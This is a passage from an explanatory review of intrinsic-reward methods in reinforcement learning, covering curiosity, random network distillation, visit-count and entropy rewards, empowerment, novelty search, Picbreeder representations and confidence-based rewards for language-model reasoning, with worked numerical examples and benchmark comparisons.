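Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained and is zero exactly when no information is gained. One assumption is that the noise follows the same bell curve everywhere. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the result is a little weaker than that, because a lower limit on the reward doesn't guarantee that the more informative of two observations will earn more.

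*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs* takes a different approach and subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error:

rₜⁱ = ‖sₜ₊₁ − f(sₜ, aₜ)‖² − λΣ(sₜ, aₜ)

The network estimates Σ, the part of the error that more data couldn't remove, and λ is a weight. For the coin screen, the squared error and the variance are both 0.25, so with λ = 1 the reward is zero. However, a network may need a lot of data to estimate the noise well, and until then the robot could spend a long time watching the coin.

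Both approaches have trouble with patterns that take a long time to learn. Suppose a screen shows a random-looking sequence of 1,000 shapes and then repeats it. For the first 1,000 shapes, the robot can't tell this screen from the coin. If it leaves early, it will miss a pattern it could have learned, but if it always stays in case a pattern appears, it will never stop watching the coin. No reward can fully solve this problem, because a robot can't know that a sequence will never repeat.

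### Disagreement and information gain

A robot can also look for noise by training several models instead of one. Each starts with different random parameters, and the reward is the variance of their predictions:

rₜⁱ = Varᵢ[fᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)]

Suppose three models give a circle probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The variance is about 0.107. After enough viewings, all three predict 0.5 for the coin screen and the correct shape for the alternating screen, so the reward is zero for both. The reward is high only where the models have not yet seen enough data to agree. According to *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (2022), this lets agents explore environments with random elements. But if all three models are too simple in the same way, they may agree on a wrong prediction, and the robot will get no reward for going back to check.

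Disagreement is an easily computed substitute for information gain, which is how much an observation is expected to reduce a learner's uncertainty about how the world works. Suppose the robot finds a third screen and assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two theories, that its shapes alternate and that a coin flip chooses them. It expects a change with probability 0.75, because a change is certain under the first theory and has a probability of 0.5 under the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability of alternation rises to 2/3 if the shape changes and falls to zero if it doesn't.

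For each outcome, the information gained is

KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(h) × log₂(new(h) / old(h))

where the sum is over the theories h. A change provides 0.08 bits and no change provides 1 bit, so the expected gain is 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 1, or about 0.31 bits. The expected surprise is larger, 0.81 bits. The other 0.5 bits would remain even if the robot knew which theory was true, because half the time a coin would be choosing the shapes. Once the robot is certain about the coin, its expected surprise is 1 bit and its expected information gain is zero.

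Whether this solves the noisy-TV problem depends largely on what the information is about. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, considers a system that rewards information about the current hidden state of the world. Each throw of a fair die then provides log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, because the agent didn't know which face would come up. The agent can therefore keep collecting reward by watching the die, just as it could by watching a noisy television. An agent rewarded only for information about the die's probabilities would soon get little reward from further throws.

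Belikov defines learning progress in the same way, as a change in the agent's beliefs about its model's parameters, and treats the fall in prediction error as an approximation of it. Calculating this change exactly is usually impossible for a large network, since the agent would have to consider every possible setting of millions of parameters. Measuring how much a few models disagree takes much less computation.

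### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoid the problem of predicting a random future by having the agent predict something that isn't random. They use two networks. The target network gets random parameters, which never change, and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The predictor network tries to produce the same list. The reward is its squared error:

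rₜⁱ = ‖f̂(xₜ) − f(xₜ)‖²

where f is the target and f̂ the predictor. Suppose the target turns an image of room 3 into (0.3, −1.2) and the untrained predictor outputs (0, 0). The reward is 0.3² + 1.2², or 1.53. After some training on images of room 3, the predictor outputs (0.2, −1.1) and the reward is 0.02. The numbers have no meaning, but the target produces the same ones every time it receives the same image. The predictor is usually accurate on images like those it has trained on and inaccurate on others, so its error is a measure of novelty.

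This works because it avoids some errors that give a robot no reason to explore. An ordinary predictor may make errors because it has too little data, because the outcome is random, because the model lacks information or is too simple, or because training failed to find good parameters. Only having too little data is a reason to explore. A fixed target removes the randomness, and Burda and colleagues can choose one simple enough for the predictor to learn. Failed training can still cause errors.

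The robot soon becomes familiar with both shapes on the coin screen, and its reward falls to almost zero. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that an agent may ignore a television that flips between a few images yet get stuck in front of one that always shows a new image. An agent using random network distillation could get stuck too, unless the predictor learns to treat all the images as similar.

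A predictor that generalizes too well creates the opposite problem. If it matched the target on every possible image, it would give no reward for anything, however novel. Burda and colleagues trained a predictor mostly on pictures of the digit 0, with varying numbers of pictures of another digit. Its error on the other digit was high when it had seen few examples and fell as it saw more, so the error still reflected novelty. Still, *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists the fading reward as one of the method's two serious drawbacks, along with its sensitivity to the target's initial parameters.

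### Entropy rewards and visit counts

An agent can also explore by counting its visits to each state, without predicting anything. In a building with only a few rooms, a robot can track n(s), the number of times it has visited room s, and receive a reward of 1/n(s) or 1/√n(s). On its fourth visit to a room, it receives 0.25 under the first rule and 0.5 under the second. Both rules encourage it to go where it has been least often, but the second gives larger rewards for return visits.

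Images rarely repeat exactly, so simple counting doesn't work. In the random half of the *Curiosity-Critic* grid, each cell can show 2²⁰⁰ different pictures. If the agent counts pictures, nearly every one is new and it earns the maximum reward forever, but if it counts its visits to each cell, the reward fades. The same formula can therefore lead the agent into the random half or away from it, depending on what counts as a state. Another approach estimates how common each kind of observation is, so a new image can have a "pseudo-count" above zero if the agent has seen similar ones.

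State entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its time:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

where p(s) is the share of time it spends in state s. A robot that never leaves one room has an entropy of 0 bits. If it spends 70 percent of its time in that room and 10 percent in each of the others, the entropy is 1.36 bits, and if it divides its time equally among the four rooms, the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum. For images, a program can turn each observation into features and measure the distance to its nearest neighbors among earlier observations. A large distance means that the agent has seen little like it, so the agent gets more reward.

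An entropy reward differs from curiosity when a building is easy to predict. If the robot already knows that 50 identical rooms lie behind 50 identical doors, it can't learn much by visiting them, but an entropy reward will still send it through every door. These visits waste battery unless one of the rooms might later matter for a reason that the robot's model leaves out.

Practical details can also change what the reward encourages. Belikov warns about rescaling novelty within each new batch of experience. If the robot gradually restricts itself to one corner, its recent paths differ only slightly, but rescaling makes those differences look large again. The robot can keep getting high rewards while it explores less and less.

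### Competence, or having control

Competence rewards measure what an agent can bring about. The best-known measure is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's choice of action can carry about what happens next:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

where A is the action, S′ is the next state and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions in s. For any one way of choosing,

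I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

The first term is high when many outcomes are possible, and the second is low when the agent can predict which outcome each action will produce.

Suppose a robot on an open floor can move in four directions. Each move leads to a different place, so its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave it where it is, so it has only three possible outcomes and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. In a cage that keeps it from moving, its empowerment is 0. A robot that seeks high empowerment will avoid the corner and the cage without needing a rule about either.

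Such a robot won't seek out the coin screen. If pressing a button makes a coin choose the next shape, the outcome has an entropy of 1 bit both before and after we know that the robot pressed the button, so the difference is zero. The robot may instead get stuck at a lamp with 16 settings and a button for each, where its choice of button gives it 4 bits of control. Belikov compares this to people who can't stop playing computer games. Two robots could get stuck in a similar way by exchanging messages. If one can send any of eight messages and the other always gives a different reply to each, the first has 3 bits of control over what it will hear, even though the messages may be meaningless.

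Belikov doubts that a better reward can solve this problem and suggests changing the environment instead. If a low battery made the robot's motors unreliable, the robot would have less control over its movements and its empowerment would fall. It would then have a reason to leave the lamp and recharge, even without a reward for reaching the charger. Belikov proposes experiments to test this.

Calculating empowerment one step at a time can miss delayed effects. Suppose the robot chooses twice between a red and a blue button, and a light then comes on only if the choices differ. If the robot chooses at random each time, we can't predict the light from either choice alone, so each carries 0 bits of information about it. Together, the two choices determine the light and carry 1 bit. Multi-step versions of empowerment can detect this, but the number of action sequences grows very quickly with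 their length.

A program can train a network to predict the robot's action a from the state s before it and the state s′ after it. The reward is log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a | s), where q is the probability the network assigns to the action and π is the probability that the policy chooses it. If the robot picks one of four moves with equal probability, the reward is 2 bits when the network assigns probability 1 to the correct move and 0 when it assigns 1/4 to each.

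*Diversity Is All You Need*, by Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues, applies the same idea to skills, which last longer than single actions:

1. At the start of each trial, the program picks a skill number z at random and gives it to the policy.
2. The policy acts for the whole trial with z as one of its inputs.
3. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the states the agent visits and guesses z.
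4. The agent receives a reward of log₂ q(z | s) − log₂ p(z), where q is the discriminator's probability for the correct skill and p is the probability of picking that skill at the start.

With four skills, p(z) is 0.25. At first, the discriminator can only give the correct skill a probability of 0.25, so the reward is 0. If skill 4 visits room 4 slightly more often than the other skills do, the discriminator learns to associate that room with skill 4. Skill 4 then earns more reward for going there, so it goes there more often. Eventually each skill might have its own room. If the discriminator then gives the correct skill a probability of 0.9, the reward is 1.85 bits.

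The full objective also encourages varied actions within each skill and rewards skills that can be identified from the states the agent visits, not from its actions. This is meant to stop the agent from distinguishing its skills by meaningless gestures. But the skills can still be trivial. If the discriminator receives the robot's exact position, the robot could use the four corners of room 1 as its four skills and never open a door. The reward also discourages learning two ways to reach the same place, since arriving there wouldn't show which skill the agent had used, and it doesn't specify how to combine skills into a plan.

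### The dark room

A curious agent tries to increase its surprise, but some neuroscientists think that living things do the opposite. Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that an organism acts and learns to keep a quantity called free energy low. Surprise is −log p(o), where o is what the organism observes. Free energy is never less than surprise, so keeping it low also keeps surprise low.

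Critics object that the best way to avoid surprise is to find a dark, silent room and stay there. The robot that pushed against the end wall of room 1 all day had found a similar way to avoid surprise. Animals don't generally live like this, even when they have a safe burrow.

Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on what an organism expects. An animal that has evolved to move around and eat expects to be fed and active, so starving in a dark room would be very surprising to it. If the robot's model gives a charged battery a probability of 0.99, finding it charged gives a surprise of 0.01 bits, while finding it flat gives 6.64 bits. The robot can therefore keep its surprise low only by going to the charger.

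In later versions of the theory, the agent also considers information gain. It scores each plan by how much the observations it expects differ from those it prefers, minus the information it expects to gain, and chooses the plan with the lowest score. In a simple example, a robot that stays in the dark until its battery runs out learns nothing, so nothing is subtracted and the plan scores 6.64. A trip that passes the charger and offers 0.31 bits of information scores 0.01 − 0.31, or −0.30, so the robot makes the trip.

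This answers the objection, but it weakens the case for learning without goals, because the expectation of a charged battery can't be an ordinary prediction. If the robot learned it from experience, then after a month with a flat battery it would expect a flat battery and have no reason to leave the dark. Evolution or a designer has to keep the expectation fixed, and it then functions as a goal. A reward of log₂ p(o), with p set by these fixed expectations, would rank observations in the same order as the expectations do.

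Information gain is better at keeping an agent without such preferences out of the dark room, because the agent has more to learn from an unexplored building. But once it has learned everything it can about the building, information gain no longer gives it a reason to leave the dark room.

### The task is gone but the reward remains

The curiosity, entropy and competence methods above all give an agent a number to maximize. Q-learning, for example, can use −log₂ p or 1/n in place of the reward for reaching the charger without changing its update rule. But Q-learning becomes harder to use, because intrinsic rewards change as the agent learns. The estimate that going into room 3 is worth 1 bit may be out of date by the time it has spread back to room 1.

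Designers also have to make choices that can reintroduce a task. In many games, the agent receives a signal when it loses. Burda and colleagues removed this signal from their curiosity study because an agent can get a high score in some games, such as *Breakout*, with only a reward of 1 for every moment it stays alive. Without the signal, losing was like any other event, but the agents still tended to avoid it because it sent them back to the beginning, which they could already predict.

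Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, argue that intrinsic rewards don't go far enough. A curious agent still maximizes a single number that depends on its environment. It may learn a lot about that environment, but what it learns may be hard to reuse elsewhere. They propose that an agent instead seek control over its own knowledge, which they call representational empowerment.

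In their example, from the game *Minecraft*, an agent with ordinary empowerment might build a wooden fortress that gives it a lot of control over the surrounding forest. If the agent then moves to a desert, the fortress is useless. An agent that has learned about materials and building techniques can build a new shelter from whatever it finds there.

Zhou and colleagues divide the agent into two parts. A "curator" maintains a library Z of things the agent knows, such as small programs, and an "executor" uses the library to complete tasks. When the executor has learned something new, the curator considers adding it, combining it with existing programs or removing programs that are no longer needed. To judge a possible library, it imagines applying sequences of operations ω to it, such as combining two programs or changing a setting, which produce modified libraries Z′. Its reward is

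RepEmp(Z) = max I(Z′; ω | Z)

This is the formula for empowerment again, with knowledge replacing states of the world and operations on knowledge replacing actions. A library scores well if the agent can turn it into many different libraries and predict what each operation will do.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns melodies. They compare three libraries:

| Library | Variety, in bits | Unpredictability, in bits | Score |
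|---|---|---|---|
| "Up" and "down" | 2.59 | 0 | 2.59 |
| "Move" and "repeat" | 4.17 | 0 | 4.17 |
| A neural melody generator and "repeat" | 4.39 | 0.75 | 3.64 |

"Move" can go in either direction, so it replaces "up" and "down" and leaves room for "repeat". The neural generator can produce more variety, but small changes to its settings often have unpredictable effects. The agent should therefore choose the second library.

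Zhou and colleagues estimated the numbers by hand, and no agent learned anything. They assume, for example, that the second library has 18 meaningfully different variants and the third has 21. If the third had 31, it would win. To improve on these estimates, a program would need a way to decide when two libraries meaningfully differ, since renaming a program shouldn't count as new knowledge. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing what the programs do when they run, but leave open how to measure this. The result also depends on which operations the designers allow, though Zhou and colleagues hope an agent could eventually learn new operations itself.

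The proposal also relies on reward and maximization more than its criticism of reward suggests. The curator still maximizes a number, the executor still receives extrinsic reward for completing tasks, and the curator considers a new program only if it was useful in one of those tasks. Apart from this filter, nothing in the formula favors true knowledge, so a library of false but easily rearranged beliefs could score highly. A useful first experiment would give agents the same experience, have some organize it by representational empowerment and others by a simpler rule, and compare how quickly they learn an unfamiliar task.

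## What have agents learned from intrinsic reward alone?

Keller and colleagues built 24 versions of an agent that differed mainly in their intrinsic reward. Nine used curiosity rewards, four used entropy rewards and eleven used competence rewards. The researchers let each version explore without a task and then tested how useful its world model was for tasks that people had chosen. Earlier studies compared fewer rewards, often with different learning algorithms, so it was hard to tell whether a good result came from the reward or from the rest of the agent.

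### Keeping the task out of exploration

The agents are based on DreamerV3, a program that learns a world model and uses it to improve its policy. The program takes a situation from its memory, predicts the next 15 steps with the model, and trains the policy on these predicted sequences.

The exploration policy trains only on intrinsic reward, but the program also records the task reward that the environment produces. A separate network learns to predict this task reward, and a task policy trains in imagination to collect it. Neither affects the world model or the exploration. In the four-room building, a curious robot would wander while someone noted each time it happened to touch the charger. The notes wouldn't affect where the robot went, but a planner could later use them to choose which room to head for.

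The first test is called "zero-shot" because the task policy is scored before it has collected any experience of its own. The name is a little misleading, since the policy has already learned from the recorded task rewards. If the exploring agent never found any reward, the reward predictor would learn to predict zero reward everywhere, and the policy would score badly even with a perfect world model. The score therefore depends both on whether the agent happened to explore places that mattered for the task and on how well it learned to predict them.

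In the few-shot test, the researchers discard the task policy and the reward predictor but keep the world model and the recorded experience. They train new task components for 5,000 updates with the world model fixed. The agent then practices the task for 200,000 or 500,000 steps, during which the task reward can also change the world model.

### From moving a body to making a pickaxe

In the first set of 25 tasks, agents controlled a simulated body, for example by making a two-legged figure walk. After a million steps of exploration, many of the methods scored as well in the zero-shot test as an agent that had trained on the task reward throughout. These agents received readings from their joints, so they didn't have to infer their movements from images.

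Results were much worse in Craftax, a game about gathering materials and making tools, where the agents saw only images. After 5 million steps of exploration, the best method reached 51 percent of the task-trained agent's score. Many entropy and competence methods that had beaten random exploration in body control gave no benefit in Craftax.

Keller and colleagues point to the game itself as the problem. The images don't seem to be the main obstacle, because curious agents did well from images when they controlled the two-legged figure. A moving body follows regular physics that a model can learn, while Craftax rewards achievements that build on earlier ones. An agent can't make a stone pickaxe until it has found the materials and learned how to combine them. If this takes five actions in the right order, and an agent takes each one at the right moment one time in ten, it will complete the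 sequence about once in 100,000 attempts.

Another experiment tested whether one world model could be used for several tasks. Curious agents explored an environment whose official task was to make a figure stand, and the researchers then scored the agents' models on standing, walking and running. They compared these models with the model of an agent that had gathered its experience while practicing standing, and expressed the difference in scores as a percentage of a fully task-trained agent's score. A fully task-trained agent scores about 553 on running, so if a curious agent's model scored 400 and the standing agent's model scored 200, the gain would be 36 percent.

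Curiosity did best overall on walking and running, while the competence methods did much worse when the agents had only images. This is good evidence that experience gathered for one task can be a poor basis for another. The comparison also makes it fairly easy for curiosity to do better, because an agent that has learned to stand still mostly gathers experience of standing still.

The results were patchier in a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm had six tasks. An agent using random network distillation succeeded at the microwave task every time. None of the 24 methods succeeded at the hinged cabinet task. Only Proto-RL, an entropy method, succeeded at the bottom burner task, in 20 percent of trials. Some methods ran on a different version of the code, so Keller and colleagues don't treat the kitchen results as a precise ranking.

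### What 5 million steps of curiosity saved

The best few-shot result in Craftax came from Never Give Up, which multiplies two measures of novelty. One is how much a state differs from those the agent has seen recently. The other is the error of random network distillation, which shrinks as a state becomes familiar over the agent's whole life. The robot would still get some reward for entering a room it had visited on a few earlier days but not yet today, but very little for going back in a minute later.

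After 500,000 steps of practice, this agent scored 15.8, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9. The second agent needed about 3.11 million steps to reach 15.8, so pretraining reduced the practice needed by a factor of 6.22. This factor is approximate because the two scores came from slightly different ways of choosing actions.

It also leaves out the 5 million steps of exploration. With those included, the curious agent took 5.5 million steps to reach a score that the other agent reached in 3.11 million. Exploration therefore saves steps overall only if the agent can reuse what it learned for several tasks. With two tasks and the same saving on each, the curious agent would need 6 million steps in total and the other agent 6.22 million. The case for exploration is stronger when steps are easy to collect but task reward is hard to obtain, for example because a person has to judge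 each attempt.

More practice in imagination sometimes made the agents worse at learning later. For the walking figure, increasing practice from 5,000 to 500,000 updates improved both the zero-shot score and later learning. In Craftax, the zero-shot score improved up to 50,000 updates, but later learning got worse, and much worse at 500,000. Keller and colleagues suggest that the model may predict familiar situations well but not the ones needed for further progress. A policy that practices too long in such a model becomes committed to what the agent already knows.

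### Is curiosity the best kind of intrinsic reward?

Keller and colleagues conclude that curiosity is the strongest of the three families overall. They ranked the 24 methods in each of six tests, on a scale from 0 for last place to 100 for first. The curiosity methods averaged 83, the entropy methods 65 and the competence methods 53.

However, each average covers only four methods, which the researchers selected using the same results. They took the best four of nine curiosity methods and the best four of eleven competence methods, but all four entropy methods, including the weak ones. Selection therefore probably explains some of curiosity's lead over entropy. In a separate comparison of average few-shot gains, Proto-RL gained 25.8 percent, slightly more than Never Give Up's 23.8 percent.

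Selection can't explain the low rank of the competence methods, but the test may be unfair to them in other ways. Many of these methods teach an agent a set of skills, and the researchers kept the agent's experience but not its skills. Several of the competence rewards were also simplified versions of the published ones. Keller and colleagues suggest that future world models should take skills into account, which might help on tasks that need long plans.

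Simple rewards often did as well as complicated ones. Rewarding prediction error in the world model's own features produced an average gain of 17.7 percent, compared with 12.8 percent for a version that learned separate features by predicting actions. This suggests that a good world model already provides much of what the more complicated rewards were designed to add.

### Learning games without seeing the score

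Agents have learned to play some games from curiosity alone. In 2018, Burda and colleagues rewarded agents only for prediction error in 48 Atari games and six other environments, and used the game score only to evaluate them. The agents outscored random play in 75 percent of the Atari games with features learned by guessing which action the agent had taken, and in 70 percent with random features. In *Super Mario Bros.*, they discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles in *Pong*, the rallies became so long that they broke the game's emulator.

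Random play is a weak baseline, but in some games the curious agents scored about as well as agents trained to maximize the score. In a few games, including *Ice Hockey*, the curious agents did worse than random play.

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced a standard test for methods of this kind. An agent first explores without task reward, then uses task reward to adapt to 12 body-control tasks. None of the eight methods tested solved the benchmark. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported near-optimal performance on it with agents that worked from images and learned a world model. It also found that estimates of future intrinsic reward didn't transfer easily to new tasks. This makes sense, because the places where a robot's predictions fail aren't necessarily where it will find a charger.

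### Do games reward curiosity by design?

Burda and colleagues suspect that curious agents do well partly because game designers lead players from one new thing to the next. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. The more bricks the ball hits, the more complicated the remaining pattern becomes, so a curious agent has a reason to keep hitting them. Each brick is also worth points, so the agent raises its score without being trained to do so.

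This explanation is plausible, and it limits what we can conclude from games. Designers have a good reason to put points near new things, because a boring game wouldn't sell, but warehouses and power stations aren't designed to reward exploration.

How skilled an agent appears also depends on the measure. Burda and colleagues reported the length of play in *Pong* because the score is meaningless when one agent controls both sides. Long rallies look like skill if the aim is to keep the ball in play, but a player scores by ending the rally.

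In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) compared agents trained on three Atari games with the score, curiosity or both as the reward. The table gives the average game reward per step over all of training. ICM is curiosity with features learned by guessing actions, and RND is random network distillation.

| Agent | *Breakout* | *Seaquest* | *Montezuma's Revenge* |
|---|---|---|---|
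| Random play | 0.007 | 0.155 | 0.0003 |
| Score only | 0.058 | 0.764 | 0.0003 |
| ICM only | 0.070 | 0.179 | 0.0000 |
| RND only | 0.079 | 0.142 | 0.216 |
| Score and ICM | 0.130 | 1.738 | 1.062 |
| Score and RND | 0.074 | 1.099 | 4.237 |

In *Breakout*, both curious agents did slightly better than the agent trained on the score. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, the curious agents did about as well as random play. *Montezuma's Revenge* gives points so rarely that the agent trained on the score learned almost nothing, while the RND agent scored some points even though it wasn't rewarded for them. Adding the score to RND's reward raised its average score about twentyfold.

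So the behavior that satisfies curiosity also earns points in some games but not in others. Even in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where curiosity was most useful, the agent benefited greatly from a signal that showed which of its discoveries were worth repeating. Each agent has only one figure per game, so small differences may be due to chance.

### Does curious play look human?

Matusch and colleagues also asked which measures best match how people play. They added *Minecraft* to the three Atari games, shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness, and listed the different images each agent saw. Human similarity is the number of images on both the agent's list and the human list, divided by the number on either. For example, if people saw 10 different images and an agent saw 20, with 6 in common, the similarity is 6/24, or 0.25.

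Across 26 combinations of agent and game, an agent's similarity to human players correlated at 0.89 with the entropy of its observations, 0.79 with information gain, 0.66 with empowerment and 0.67 with task reward. Matusch and colleagues therefore recommend intrinsic rewards over task reward for building agents that behave like human players.

The evidence does not fully support this. The measure compares what appears on the screen, ignoring the order of events and the actions that led to them. An agent that enters a room by accident therefore scores the same as one that planned to go there. Random play in *Breakout* had a similarity of 0.025, compared with 0.035 for the most humanlike agents. These figures are low partly because the agents played for 100 million frames and the people for only about 250,000.

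The comparison also included an agent that did nothing. It scored lowest on every measure, which makes the measures look more closely related than they would be among agents that play. Nobody knows what instructions the human players had received. Players told to get a high score might behave differently from players who were free to look around.

### Who decides what counts as success?

All of these studies score agents on things that people chose, such as walking, making tools, earning points or seeing what human players see. Matusch and colleagues discuss several alternatives, but none of them avoids such choices completely. Counting the rooms an agent has visited only works in an environment where rooms matter and someone can identify them. Information gain applies almost anywhere, but it isn't clear which behavior it reflects, and an agent trained to maximize it has an advantage on that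 measure. Testing agents on later tasks gives a clearer answer, but designing those tasks takes knowledge of the environment. If Craftax had no pickaxes and gave points for seeing many different landscapes, the ranking of the 24 methods might be quite different.

### Searching for novelty in a maze

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley went further in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), arguing that pursuing an objective can prevent a search from reaching it. Their method, novelty search, uses evolution instead of reinforcement learning. It starts with a population of small neural networks, each of which steers a simulated robot through a maze. It keeps some of the networks, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats. Novelty search keeps the networks whose robots end up far from where earlier robots ended up, whereas an ordinary search would keep those whose robots end up closest to the exit.

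Suppose a dead end stops 2 meters from the exit, and the only real route starts in the opposite direction. Robot A finishes at the end of the dead end. Robot B goes a little way along the real route and finishes 12 meters from the exit. An ordinary search keeps A and discards B. Most altered copies of A finish in the same dead end, and any that leave it score worse until they have completed nearly the whole route.

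Novelty search may also keep A at first. But once several robots have finished within 10 centimeters of that spot, another robot that stops there has a novelty of at most 0.1. If B finished 8 meters from its nearest neighbor, its novelty is 8, so the program keeps B, and some of B's copies go a little farther along the route.

Lehman and Stanley called such mazes deceptive. In the harder of their two mazes, novelty search reached the exit in nearly every run, while the search aimed at the exit usually got stuck.

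The search got stuck partly because it measured progress by straight-line distance, which ignores walls. If it had used the length of the shortest open route, it would have had no dead end to get stuck in, but calculating that route already solves the maze. In difficult problems, people often don't know which intermediate steps lead to a solution, so they could realistically choose a misleading measure of progress.

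Critics object that the measure of novelty already reflects what matters for the task. Lehman and Stanley compared robots by where they finished, and the task was to finish in a particular place. If the maze is 20 meters square and we treat each square meter as a different place, there are only 400 places to finish. A search that keeps finding new ones will probably find the exit before long. If the program instead compared each robot's position at ten moments during its run, there would be up to 400¹⁰, or about 10²⁶, possible results. The search could then keep finding new paths almost forever without leaving one half of the maze.

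Finishing position is much less specific than an objective, because the same measure works wherever the exit is. That makes it more like an inductive bias than a goal. Still, the people who chose it knew that the task was to get somewhere. They also had to decide that reaching the exit counted as success, because novelty search treats the exit like any other new place.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

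An objective may also affect a network's internal organization. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune, Lehman, Stanley and colleagues looked for this effect in networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that turned the coordinates of a point into a color. Users picked one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and the program made altered copies. They didn't have to aim for any particular picture, and they often changed direction when something interesting appeared. One line of breeding led to a picture of a skull.

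Kumar and colleagues trained a second network with the same layout and random parameters to copy the skull by gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting parameters to reduce error. The two skulls looked the same. They then drew the output of every neuron as a picture and varied the parameters one at a time.

In the Picbreeder network, symmetrical patterns appeared in the early layers and persisted through the later ones. Changing a single parameter could open the skull's mouth or make it wink. In the trained network, the two sides didn't become symmetrical until the final layer, and changing any single parameter distorted the skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization "fractured" and "entangled", and the Picbreeder network's "unified" and "factored", because the Picbreeder network represents each regularity once and keeps independent features separate.

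Their main explanation is the order in which the networks acquired these features. Symmetry appeared in the Picbreeder line between the 20th and 36th steps, long before the skull, and later pictures built on it. The second network was trained directly on the finished skull, so nothing in particular led it to learn symmetry first.

The skulls are good evidence that identical behavior can come from very different internal structures, but weaker evidence against objectives. Picbreeder had no fixed target, but people chose at every step, and they tend to like symmetry and faces. Their choices were in effect a long series of rewards. The trained network saw only one picture and never had to vary it. It might have learned a unified structure from thousands of different skulls, a possibility Kumar and colleagues leave open. They closely examined only three pictures, and it isn't clear how far the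 result applies to large language models.

The two networks also came from different algorithms, since Picbreeder starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons. In 2011, Brian Woolley and Stanley used Picbreeder's algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, without people guiding the search. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that the algorithm alone doesn't explain the tidy structure. But the experiment both removed the human choices and added a fixed target, so it can't show which change mattered.

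*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human users with vision-language models, which process images and text. It repeated the analysis on one skull and called the result promising. If the result holds up, a search can produce this kind of structure without a person choosing at every step. But vision-language models learn from pictures and descriptions that people made, so their choices may still reflect human tastes.

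In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether a network's internal structure affects later learning. In one experiment, they started with a network that computed y = |x|, a V shape symmetrical around zero. They trained it on a slightly different slope using only the right half of the V, then trained it back to the original slope, and repeated this many times. They then checked whether it still got the left half right.

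A unified network might calculate k|x|, with one parameter k for both halves. If training on the right half changes k from 1 to 1.1, the left half changes too, and training k back to 1 restores both. In an entangled network, changes that correct the right half can disturb the left in unrelated ways, and the damage builds up. Lehman and Stanley found that unified networks they built by hand forgot much less than networks they trained from scratch, and that Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage.

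A network with separate parameters for the two halves would also pass this test, because training on the right wouldn't change the left. The experiment is therefore better evidence against entanglement than for sharing. The unified network can also lose its advantage if the new slope is too far from the old one, because gradient descent can then break the shared structure. And if only the right half is supposed to change, sharing k makes the left half wrong. Whether the two halves should share a parameter depends on whether they change together, which examples from the right half can't show.

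## Can language models improve their reasoning without outside checks?

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by having it attempt problems for reward. In mathematics and programming, they mostly use verifiable rewards, which depend on an outside check, such as whether the answer matches a known solution or the program passes a test. Since 2025, researchers have tried replacing the outside check with a signal from the model itself, such as its confidence. Like curiosity rewards, these rewards are intrinsic, but rewarding confidence trains a model to reduce its uncertainty, whereas rewarding curiosity leads an agent to seek uncertainty.

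### How verifiable rewards work

The model receives a question x with a known answer y*, writes out its reasoning and gives an answer y. The reward is

r(y, y*) = 1 if y = y*, and 0 otherwise

Nobody has to grade the reasoning, but somebody has to supply the questions and answers.

Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO. The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO compares each reward with the group's average:

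advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and is right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage is 1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

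On a single question, a verifiable reward can make the model give a right answer more often only if it already gives that answer sometimes. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) cites evidence that verified training may mostly make such answers more frequent. In an earlier study, this training made models more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but not more likely to solve it at least once in many attempts.

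### Rewarding confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, kept GRPO but replaced the verifiable reward with "self-certainty". Self-certainty measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from being equal:

self-certainty = (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ pₜ)

where T is the number of tokens in the response, pₜ is the set of probabilities for token t, and U gives every token the same probability. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewarded low entropy instead:

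reward = −(1/T) Σ H(pₜ)

The table gives both rewards for one token, chosen from four possible ones.

| Probabilities | Self-certainty, in bits | Entropy reward, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.62 | −1.36 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.99 | −0.24 |
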